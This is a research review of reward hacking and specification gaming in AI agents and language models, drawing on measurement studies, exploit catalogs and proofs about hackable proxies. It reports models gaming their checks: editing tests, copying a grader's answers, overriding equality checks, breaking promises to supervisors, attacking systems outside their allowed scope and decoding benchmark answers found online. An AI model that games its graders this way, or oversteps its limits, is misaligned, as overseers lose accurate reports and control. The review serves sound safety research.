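The defender and the skeptic eventually found that they disagreed about the role of the learned value function. The defender thought the agent maximizes this function. The skeptic thought it was only one part of how the agent makes decisions, alongside habits, memories and particular goals such as finding a jeweler. In the skeptic's view, a high score from the value function is usually a side effect of the agent getting what it wants, and the agent has no special interest in the score.

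They tested this on particular designs. In one, the agent considers possible futures h, gives each a score U(h), and picks one with probability

P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Σ exp(U(h′)/T),

where the sum covers all the futures and T sets how random the choice is. When T is small, the agent nearly always picks the highest score. Even with T = 100, a Liemond future that scores 1,000 would be about 20,000 times as likely as a diamond future that scores 10. The skeptic agreed that U has to be robust in this agent. But they didn't expect anyone to build a competent agent this way, because considering every future takes far too much computation and the result is obviously fragile. The defender replied that clever approximations exist for some problems. They also saw no reason why an approximation should happen to leave out the bad plans and keep the good ones.

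They disagreed about a more common design, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and the value function only trains it. The skeptic argued that such an actor follows habits that past scores strengthened, rather than choosing whatever would score highest, and that making Liemonds was never one of those habits. The defender expected the actor to absorb the value function's mistakes. If the value function overrates blue diamonds, training will strengthen whatever leads to blue diamonds, and an intelligent actor that later finds blue paint might paint its diamonds.

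The paint example is convincing, but it is an easier case than the original one. The agent encountered blue diamonds in training, so training could have led it to value blue, but it never encountered Liemonds. The example therefore supports the claim that agents will exploit mistakes that affected their training, which is weaker than the claim that they will seek out mistakes that had no effect on it.

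The defender worried less about agents that learn directly from rewards, without a value function, but doubted that anyone could make such agents very capable. That doubt now looks wrong, because DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its 2025 reasoning model R1 without a separate value network.

The skeptic seems right that a flawed value function doesn't automatically make an agent search for its flaws. But this gives the developers limited protection, because the agent can end up with Liemonds without searching for them. It only has to learn that they exist, perhaps because a supplier offers them, and then compare two plans it already knows about. The skeptic had granted that an agent which can't tell a Liemond from a diamond would gladly accept a Liemond. So Turner's objection weakens the case for making values robust to every input, but they still need to be robust to the inputs an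 agent will meet in ordinary work, which is close to the standard Carlsmith proposes.

### Do trained models pursue the score?

Both sides of the debate accepted that a trained agent wouldn't pursue its reward as such, and disagreed only about the values it would learn. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this shared assumption. Most of the researchers were at OpenAI or at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior. They wanted to know whether a model follows its grader, the automatic process that scores its work during training.

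Behavior alone usually can't show this, for the same reason that Turner's two children look alike at first. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader acts like one that tries to do what its developers intend. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If R is how often a copy uses the style in question, the measure is

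Δ = logit R(grader likes it, leadership doesn't) − logit R(leadership likes it, grader doesn't),

where logit R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

They went to this much trouble for two reasons. If the instructions simply stated an odd preference, a model might not believe it or might recognize it as a test. And in early trials that described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that other parties wanted the same thing, so a model could seem to follow the grader while trying to serve its users.

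The researchers first checked the method on three models, each deliberately trained to please a different party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). It identified the right party in most cases. However, it found that the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of coding tasks. The researchers attribute this to the model's training, which had worked less well, but the method could also be somewhat biased toward the grader. Such a bias would matter less for comparisons between stages of the same training run.

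They then applied it to four checkpoints (saved stages) of the run in which OpenAI trained its o3 model by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets, and results were mixed on the other two. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the later checkpoints behaved much like the earlier ones.

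The most striking result comes from a task that tests honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but can then finish the work only by using it. This time the documents described the grader and the leadership as having opposite preferences about honesty and finishing the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
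|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read the documents. So the experiment mainly shows that the model became honest when it believed honesty would score well. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce something like Turner's second child. It counts against a reassuring reading of Pope's objection, because here training strengthened a tendency to follow the score. It also makes Turner's advice harder to follow, since developers who want an agent to care about the work may instead train it to care about the grade. But Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish a model that pursues high grades for their own sake from one that pursues them to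 protect some other goal.

The experiment doesn't settle the diamond debate. The grader is outside the model, whereas the debate was about flaws in the agent's own values. The documents also described what the grader liked, and the forbidden tool was an obvious way to cheat. A model can follow a preference it has learned about without searching for exploits that nobody has thought of. The paper also reports evidence from Anthropic that is more relevant to the debate. In Claude Fable 5, a model from 2026, researchers found different internal patterns for training environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and the difference grew during training. When they suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward. Training therefore seems to build machinery for noticing loopholes, at least when the training environments contain them,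 although the skeptic had argued that it wouldn't.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on one model, and there are several possible explanations, including differences in how much reinforcement learning the models had and what it consisted of. The finding is still a reason not to assume that the o3 result holds for reinforcement learning in general.

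### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Researchers at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research are trying to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), quantifies the training pressures behind these changes so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, offers the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

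A simple example shows why a capable agent might search for loopholes. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at tasks, spread evenly over 100 environments. A habit that helps in only one environment can be reinforced at most 100 times, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing it could be reinforced on all 10,000 attempts. This assumes that what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over to the others, which may not be true.

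In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. Each tenfold drop in the initial frequency of reward-seeking therefore requires about the same proportional increase in variety for it to dominate.

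The obvious remedy for Liemonds is to train the agent in more environments, so that its developers see and correct more of its mistakes. That should leave fewer errors for a new environment to expose. But if the hypothesis is right, the same variety would favor an agent that cares about its grade, and that agent would have a reason to look for the remaining errors. The framework and the toy model concern which traits spread, so they can't show how good the agent would be at finding exploits its developers had missed.

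## Catalogs of specification gaming: how often do designers miss exploits?

The first two steps of the argument, that designers miss exploits and that capable optimizers find them, describe things that have already happened many times. Two catalogs from 2018 collect early cases. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started the better-known one as a spreadsheet, merging several older lists into 30 examples and adding a form for anyone to submit more. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reported about 60. An April 2024 copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 74 lines including headings, so it holds roughly 70 examples.

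The list includes only behaviors that are clearly hacks, not solutions that are merely poor or surprising. Deciding what qualifies takes judgment, because good but surprising solutions look similar to hacks. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that astonished human experts and helped it win. Krakovna and colleagues place that move on the same spectrum as the hacks and say they have no objective way to draw a line between them.

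The other catalog, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, covers programs that evolve. A computer generates many variants of a design, keeps the ones that score best, alters them at random and repeats the process. The catalog collects fact-checked stories from researchers who had watched this process go wrong, or go unexpectedly right. Lehman and colleagues explain that few of the stories had appeared in print because researchers who run into a surprise usually fix the bug or change the experiment, and the surprise is reduced to a single data point.

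### Three exploits and what their designers overlooked

In 2017 researchers trained a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, which is high when the red block sits on the blue one. The arm flipped the red block over instead, which put its bottom face a block's height off the table and earned the reward. To rule this out, the designers would have had to specify that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. They had assumed, probably without noticing, that the block would stay the right way up.

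The same year, Christiano and others trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People judged its attempts, because it is easier to recognize a grasp than to write a formula for one. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. The designers had overlooked how little the judges could see. Christiano later told a story about a larger failure of this kind, in which an AI shows its raters false footage. But the hand's behavior required no understanding of cameras, because training strengthened whatever behavior the judges liked.

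*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) briefly retells the third story, which is from 1998. A researcher used digital evolution to find ways of landing an aircraft in a simulator, where a gentle landing meant a small force. One solution applied a force so large that the computer couldn't store the number. It overflowed, and the simulator recorded the force as zero and scored the landing as perfect. The simulator's arithmetic was valid only within a certain range, and nothing in the score kept the search inside it.

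### Could the designers have guessed?

The unknown-unknowns argument would be weak if these were all cases of carelessness, because a more careful designer could then avoid them. The table sorts six well-known cases into three groups. An exploit counts as carelessness if someone who read the scoring rule and spent a few minutes looking for other ways to raise the score would probably have found it. It counts as a known type in a new place if earlier cases would have put its type on a checklist, but not the particular trick. It counts as unguessable if no earlier case of its type was on record.

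| Exploit | What the designers overlooked | Group |
|---|---|---|
| A robot arm flips a Lego block (2017) | The bottom face is also high if the block is upside down | Careless |
| A boat in a racing game circles forever, hitting the same targets (2016) | Bonus points along the way can be worth more than finishing | Known type in a new place |
| A robot hand hovers in front of the camera (2017) | The judges see only what the camera shows | Known type in a new place |
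| A program finds a bug in the arcade game Q*bert that gives it a huge score (2018) | The game itself had a bug | Known type in a new place |
| A simulated walker hooks its legs together and slides (2019) | The simulator's physics allowed it | Known type in a new place |
| An aircraft lands with a force so large that it counts as zero (1998) | Numbers in the simulator can overflow | Nobody could have guessed |

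The sorting is rough, and hindsight makes every exploit look easier to foresee than it was. The boat arguably counts as careless, because theorists had worked out in 1999 which bonuses are safe to add. The aircraft is also debatable. Programmers had known about overflow for decades, but they thought of it as an accident rather than something a search would exploit. After the aircraft case, designers could add "the search exploits a bug in the simulator" to the checklist, so the Q*bert player and the walker are in the middle group.

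Most of these cases are therefore like the Circored plant. With a checklist, the designers would have known where to look for trouble, but not that the walker could hook its legs together. These cases are enough for the first step of the argument, which only requires that designers miss particular exploits. They give less support to the idea that an AI's exploits are beyond human imagination. They also suggest an easy remedy, since designers who go through a list of known types will catch some exploits they would otherwise miss.

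### What a catalog can't measure

The catalogs show that designers have missed exploits in evolved programs, in systems trained on a formula and in systems trained on human judgments. But they can't show how often this happens, because they leave out the systems that never found an exploit or had none to find.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers trained 50,000 systems in the years the list covers. If one system in 100 used an exploit, there would be 500 cases, and if one case in eight reached the list, it would have about 60 entries. The list would also have about 60 entries if the true rate were ten times higher, with one system in ten using an exploit, but only one case in 80 reached the list.

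The entries also aren't a fair sample of exploits. People submit funny examples, such as the boat that goes in circles, but don't bother to submit the tenth program that crashed its own test. Dull exploits are more likely to end up as bug fixes. This also makes the list's growth hard to interpret. The list doubled in its first two years, then gained only about ten entries in the next four, even though people were building far more AI systems than before. Interest in submitting examples probably fell faster than the number of examples.

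### Studies that count every run

In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a report on cheating by the newest models of the time. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), an overview from Yudkowsky's institute, reprints the report's figures for one experiment on how instructions affect cheating. With the original wording, the model cheated in 80 percent of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the figure at 80 percent, and when the model was asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, it cheated in 95 percent. The figures are all multiples of five, so each may come from as few as 20 runs. In that case the apparent increase is only three runs and could easily be chance. Even so, polite requests didn't come close to stopping this model from cheating.

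Cheating can be hard to count when an honest solution and a trick both pass the test. Zhong and colleagues solved this by making tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. They started with 349 tasks that involve repairing real software and 103 programming puzzles, and made two versions of each in which the tests contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that a function returns 2, while the test passes only if it returns 3. They told the models to follow the instructions, not to change the tests, and to stop if they found such a contradiction.

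On the repair tasks where two tests contradict each other, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 50 percent and OpenAI's o3 49 percent. In the version with a single wrong test, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the repair tasks but 2.9 percent of the puzzles. Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods, such as counting calls to a function so that the function could give a different answer the second time. One test required the same value to equal two different pieces of text, so GPT-5 defined an object that counts as equal to any text.

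Those rates describe what models do when a task can't be solved honestly. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), every task has an honest solution, and the shortcuts also exist in ordinary test software. In one task, a model had to search a large log file for certain records, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 looked through the folders, found an index that the grader used, and copied the answers from it in two steps.

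Thaman ran 13 models on 40 separate tasks each, plus 35 chains in which each task needs the results of the one before. The share of results with an exploit ranged from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, though a zero in a sample of this size is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3 percent. These rates are lower bounds, because exploits were identified by fixed rules that may miss new kinds. A manual check confirmed exploits in 47 of 50 flagged runs and found none in 50 unflagged runs.

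Specification gaming also happens outside programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which aren't programming tasks. In one of these, the model works in customer service and is supposed to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, but it can raise its ratings by not sending the link to angry customers. In another, the model is short of its sales quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model tested gamed most of the eight settings at least sometimes.

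*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports on tests of hacking ability in which a model has to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system. The rules limit which machines the model may attack, and all five models tested sometimes broke them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. AISI used an AI monitor to find the attempts and treats the results as lower bounds.

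These percentages can't be averaged into a single rate of specification gaming. The same disposition to exploit loopholes may produce a rate of 54 percent on impossible tasks and 14 percent on possible ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI testing, argues that a sound report has to state what counts as one attempt, how many runs there were, whether the model could see the tests or the scoring code, and how the researchers decided what was an exploit.

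### How often is the designer at fault?

Most of the percentages measure how often a model uses a loophole that is available to it, not how often a designer leaves one by mistake. Zhong and colleagues created their contradictions on purpose, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 games.

Tests whose makers wanted no loopholes give better evidence about designers. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that described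 the expected answer.

The cheating made the measurement almost useless. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted the cheating runs as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if it excluded them. METR specializes in testing AI agents and had written about this problem a year earlier. If its tasks still contained exploits, less experienced designers probably miss some too.

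Other careful testers have had similar trouble. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a test METR developed with another research group. He also says that the software company Cursor audited 731 runs by a later Claude model on a popular set of programming tasks. An AI auditor judged that in 63 percent of the successful runs, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

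Sometimes the fault is in the task rather than the score. AISI accidentally misconfigured one of its hacking tests, making it impossible to solve. The model kept working on it, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system, which set off a security alert. Ordinary mistakes can produce the same kind of impossible task that Zhong and colleagues built deliberately. *EvilGenie* (2025), another programming benchmark, reports much more reward hacking on the nine problems that are ambiguous, or whose tests contradict their instructions, than on the rest.

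None of these studies estimates what fraction of designs contain an exploit their designers missed. That would require drawing a random sample of designs and searching each one for exploits, which none of them did. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that experts who try to write exploit-proof tests for current models often fail.

### Newer and stronger models

Krakovna and colleagues predicted in 2020 that the problem would get worse, because a better algorithm can find intricate exploits that a weaker one would miss. Results since then have been mixed, partly because studies define the problem differently.

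Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheat more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite. They gave coding agents 30 large programming projects, from a small text parser to a whole operating system, and defined the "reward hacking gap" as

Δ = s_val − s_test,

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the finished program passes and s_test is the share of hidden ones. The visible tests check each feature separately, while the hidden tests combine them. Every model passed nearly all of the visible tests, and stronger models had smaller gaps. In one extreme case, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines that simply looked up the answers to the visible tests.

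That compiler was certainly an exploit, but the gap also includes ordinary failures. A weak model writing a database without cheating may get every feature to work alone but fail to make them work together. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, though some of it would be more accurately called bad programming. So their result doesn't show that stronger models are less inclined to cheat. Their other main finding is that the largest gaps grow by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in project size, but size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

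Task difficulty also matters. When Thaman made the honest solution to each task longer and harder but left the shortcuts unchanged, all 13 models cheated more. The two Claude models whose cheating rate had been zero cheated 1.2 and 1.8 percent of the time, although increases that small could be chance for any one model. But Zhong and colleagues found that models cheat more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. Both results make sense if cheating depends on how the shortcut compares with the alternative. The shortcut becomes more attractive when honest work gets harder. An impossible task has no honest solution, however, and when the task is a hard one, a model may need to understand complicated software before it can cheat.

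How developers train a model seems to matter at least as much as how capable it is. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built from the same base model. The one trained mainly by imitating examples used exploits 0.6 percent of the time, while the one trained by reinforcement learning used them 13.9 percent of the time, or 23 times as often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, and gaming rose in each pair, by between 32 and 170 percent. In a DeepSeek pair, it rose by only 56 percent. The two studies used different reinforcement-trained models and very different tests, so either study alone could easily mislead a reader about the size of the effect. But gaming was more common after reinforcement learning in every comparison, which fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that o3 came to side with its grader during training.

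AISI saw no clear trend with capability and also attributes the differences mainly to training. A model's cheating rate on one kind of test is a poor predictor of its rate on another, as *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found across its games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate METR detected, but in AISI's tests it cheated slightly less often than the older GPT-5.4.

It is therefore unclear whether specification gaming becomes more frequent as models improve. But the second step of the argument is only that capable optimizers find exploits that weaker ones can't, and the evidence for that is stronger. The exploits of 2017 were accidents that training reinforced, whereas recent models plan theirs. Rogero notes that they now take more steps and often discuss the grader in their written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which draws on companies' published and private incident reports,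 concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent did something egregious to gain lasting power.

A fall in the measured rate would be welcome but hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so easy to see. It wrote that a model that visibly misbehaved much less might be more worrying, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection.

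### What happens when somebody closes the loophole

One benchmark result also counts against the claim that patches don't help much. Thaman hardened the test environment by hiding files the model didn't need, protecting the scoring code, checking every step and varying the intermediate results. Averaged over all models and tasks, the exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the models solved about as many tasks as before. No single measure reduced exploits nearly as much as all of them together.

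This is the best evidence in these studies for ordinary testing and fixing, and someone who had read only Arbital's articles on patches probably wouldn't have predicted it. But Thaman's rules recognize six types of exploit, so if some models switched to a seventh, the switch would appear in the table as an improvement. The remaining rate may also be too high for some purposes. If each task independently carries a 0.8 percent chance of an exploit, an agent that does 500 tasks has about a 98 percent chance of using at least one. This is a nuisance in a coding assistant, where nearly all such exploits are harmless, but it would be a serious problem if a single exploit could do irreversible damage.

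Zhong and colleagues had more varied results. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them to pass, but models could still write special handling for the test cases or redefine what "equal" means. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, honest tasks. Strict instructions cut GPT-5's cheating on contradictory puzzles from 92 percent to 1 percent, although o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time. On the repair tasks, letting models report a flawed task and end the session cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

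Some cases also look like Arbital's nearest unblocked strategy. Rogero recounts that when developers at the Chinese company Alibaba blocked certain commands that its Qwen coding agents were using to fetch solutions from the software site GitHub, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands. The developers had blocked only some of the many ways to reach the solutions. Thaman's changes probably worked better because several of them removed the opportunity itself, for example by taking away a folder from which the model could copy answers.

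### Estimating the exploits nobody has seen

Suppose a developer has recorded every exploit found in testing so far. It may seem impossible to say anything about the types that are not in the record, but statisticians have a method for this. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes. If N is the number of exploits observed and n₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once among them, then

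P(the next exploit is of a new type) ≈ n₁ / N.

If a randomly chosen exploit from the record had arrived last, it would have been new only if no other recorded exploit shared its type. The chance of this is n₁/N, where N is the number of recorded exploits and n₁ is the number whose type occurs once. If the next exploit comes from the same source, its chance of being new should be about the same.

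This follows from the algebra. Let pᵢ be the share of all exploits that belong to type i. The chance that the next exploit is of a type not seen in the first N is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^N over all types. The expected value of n₁/N is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1), which is nearly the same when N is large. Using the rule doesn't require listing the unseen types or guessing how many there are.

Here is an invented record of 100 exploits.

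| Times each type occurred | Number of types | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 4 | 77 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 18 | 100 |

Eight types occurred once, so the chance that the next exploit is of a new type is about 8/100, or 8 percent. With so few exploits the estimate is rough, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 1 and 15 percent. Good and a colleague, George Toulmin, later extended the rule to longer periods. If the developer expects to see another 50 exploits, half as many as before, the expected number of new types is

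8(0.5) − 3(0.5)² + 3(0.5)³ ≈ 3.6.

The coefficients are how many types occurred once, twice and three times, and the terms for more common types are negligible. The developer can then decide whether three or four surprises are acceptable. If n₁/N hardly falls as testing continues, there are still many types to find.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a type. If the developer classed all eight rare exploits as "bugs in the test software", they would become one type that occurred eight times, and the estimate would drop from 8 percent to zero. Applying the rule to Thaman's six broad categories would give an estimate close to zero, because the categories cover everything the detection rules can find, so a new type could never show up in the count. The rule is also no use on a catalog like Krakovna's, because people submit examples that differ from those already listed, which makes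 types that occur only once far too common.

### Why the rule fails after a capability gain

The Good–Turing rule assumes that future exploits come from the same population as past ones, which Arbital's two barrels call into question.

Suppose that the developer gives the AI access to the internet, and that a share g of its exploits now depend on that access. If the rest are distributed as before, then

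P(new type) ≈ g + (1 − g) · n₁/N.

With g = 0.4 and the record above, this is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.08, or about 45 percent. The developer would still estimate 8 percent, using only the old record, which doesn't help to estimate g. The developer can learn g by collecting exploits from the more capable system, which is acceptable if the exploits are harmless. But the argument for worst-case design is about cases where the first new exploit may do irreversible harm.

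A change in difficulty can have a similar effect even if the model stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used some exploits on the harder versions of Thaman's tasks but none on the standard versions, where n₁/N would be 0/0 and the rule would give no estimate.

A new ability can open up a new type of exploit. In early 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of questions that a model answers by searching the web. As Rogero describes it, the model sometimes worked out which test it was taking, found the test's encrypted answers online and decoded them. Anthropic documented two successes and sixteen failed attempts. A model that lacked web access or couldn't recognize the test could not have done this, so no record of earlier models' exploits, however long, would have contained an example. The rule also treats all types of exploit alike. It estimates how likely the next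 exploit is to be of a new type, but not whether it would be a trick for copying answers or, as in the break-ins of July 2026, an attack on another company's computers.

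## Mathematical results on closing every loophole

A record of past exploits cannot show that none are left. Designers could avoid this problem if they could write a proxy with no exploits. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which this is possible, and they are very strict.

They use the standard model of reinforcement learning. An agent is always in one of a finite number of states, and in each state it takes one of a finite number of actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns points to actions, and the value J of a policy is the number of points it earns on average, with later points usually counting for less. Let J₁ be a policy's value under the proxy, and J₂ its value under the true reward, which represents what the designers want. The two reward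 functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π′) > J₁(π) but J₂(π′) < J₂(π).

Two reward functions, one measuring the score and the other the real result, are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the score but makes the real result worse. They are unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

### Why a correct ranking is not enough

Suppose a delivery company uses an AI to choose how to send parcels. The numbers are invented.

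| What happens to the parcel | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives today | 2 | 2 |
| It arrives tomorrow | 1 | 0.5 |
| It gets lost | 0 | 0 |
| 40% chance that it arrives today, otherwise lost | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The proxy ranks the three outcomes correctly. But a risky route with a 40 percent chance of delivery today has a true value of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which is less than the true value of certain delivery tomorrow. The risky route also scores 0.8 under the proxy, while certain delivery tomorrow scores only 0.5, so the AI takes the risky route.

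The AI makes the same mistake whenever the chance of success is between 25 and 50 percent. Below 25 percent, the proxy and the true values both favor waiting, and above 50 percent they both favor the risky route. If the AI's success rate on risky routes rises from 20 to 40 to 60 percent, it will choose correctly at first, incorrectly at 40 percent, and correctly again at 60. The mistake disappears only if the proxy values delivery tomorrow at exactly 1, halfway between the other two outcomes.

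Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the agent may use any stochastic policy (one that can choose actions at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent or one of them is trivial. Equivalent reward functions rank all policies identically, and a trivial one gives every policy the same value. The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case. A trivial proxy is useless, and an equivalent one must get every trade-off exactly right, so designers can't make a proxy safe by leaving things out.

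The proof depends on the fact that value is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · x(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and x(s, a) is how often the policy does this, with later occasions counting for less. Treat the proxy and the true reward as vectors r₁ and r₂, keep only the part that the agent's choices can affect, and scale both to length one. Now change the policy slightly so that x moves in the direction r₁ − r₂. The proxy value changes in proportion to

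r₁ · (r₁ − r₂) = 1 − r₁ · r₂,

and the true value changes by the same amount with the opposite sign. Unless the two vectors are identical, r₁ · r₂ is less than 1, so the score rises and the true value falls.

This argument applies to any set of policies that leaves room for a small change in any direction. The policies that score close to the maximum form such a set, and so do the policies that are almost free of randomness. The theorem therefore still holds if designers consider only one of these sets.

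### Shorter lists of policies

The results are better for a finite list of policies, which has no such room. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owners value each clean room at one point, but the proxy gives points only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, it has eight policies, and the proxy is unhackable on them. If the proxy leaves out the bedroom as well, it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms, even though the owners value the second outcome more. Leaving details out is roughly safe when the omitted details together matter less than any single one that remains.

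Allowing random choices removes even this protection. Suppose the robot can toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. The original proxy ignores the kitchen, so it gives this policy half a point on average and gives nothing for cleaning the kitchen every time, though the owners would prefer the clean kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies and any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, found a small gap in the proof. The theorem also requires that the policies' values of x don't all lie on a single line, a condition that is easy to meet.

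The theorem shows that a safe proxy exists, but designers would need to know a lot about the true reward to recognize it. They would also have to restrict the agent to the listed policies, for example by allowing only approved plans. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has an unhackability result for a list of just two policies, a reference policy and the one that scores highest under the repaired proxy. This rules out the case where the second policy scores higher than the reference policy under the proxy but is worse under the true reward. The guarantee is much weaker than safety under every policy, but it may be what a developer most wants to know before replacing an old system with a new one.

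### Hackable does not mean harmful

The impossibility theorem shows only that some bad switch exists, not how bad it is or whether training would ever lead to it. For example, the delivery proxy is hackable, but it never scores an outcome above its true value. Any policy that scores at least 1.9 is therefore worth at least 1.9, and an AI that can deliver every parcel today will do so.

Skalse and colleagues say that their definition may be too strict. They note that it counts policies that are excellent but score badly, most of which an agent is unlikely to come across. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes probably won't solve climate change. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the definition "clearly too restrictive". They prefer to ask whether optimizing a proxy that tracks the true reward under ordinary behavior leads to worse results than that behavior.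 This is closer to what people usually mean by reward hacking.

The theorem therefore supports only a modest version of the claim that designers miss exploits. An imperfect proxy will nearly always misrank something, but it does not follow that a capable agent will do serious damage as a result.

### How much would designers have to specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses that question for agents that fully optimize a fixed proxy. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected score on the proxy. The proxy depends only on outcomes, and the designers choose it before the agent learns about the environment.

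A result is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold T, set between the outcomes of two kinds of ignorance. In the first, a robot with random controls falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot pursues a randomly chosen goal and might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain a certain amount of information about what the designers want. Under their assumptions, the number of bits is at least

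(1/p) × [T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))].

Here B is slightly more than the expected value of pursuing a random goal. Each outcome has an average chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these averages. The factor 1/p appears because designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so they have to describe enough good ones that at least one will probably be available.

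With T = 0.5, B = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 300 kilobytes. This is less than a typical phone photo, so the formula doesn't by itself make safety impractical. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be enormous because they think safe outcomes are far rarer than one in a million. For an AI that maintains an electricity grid's software, they suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and that designers might have to describe millions or billions of them.

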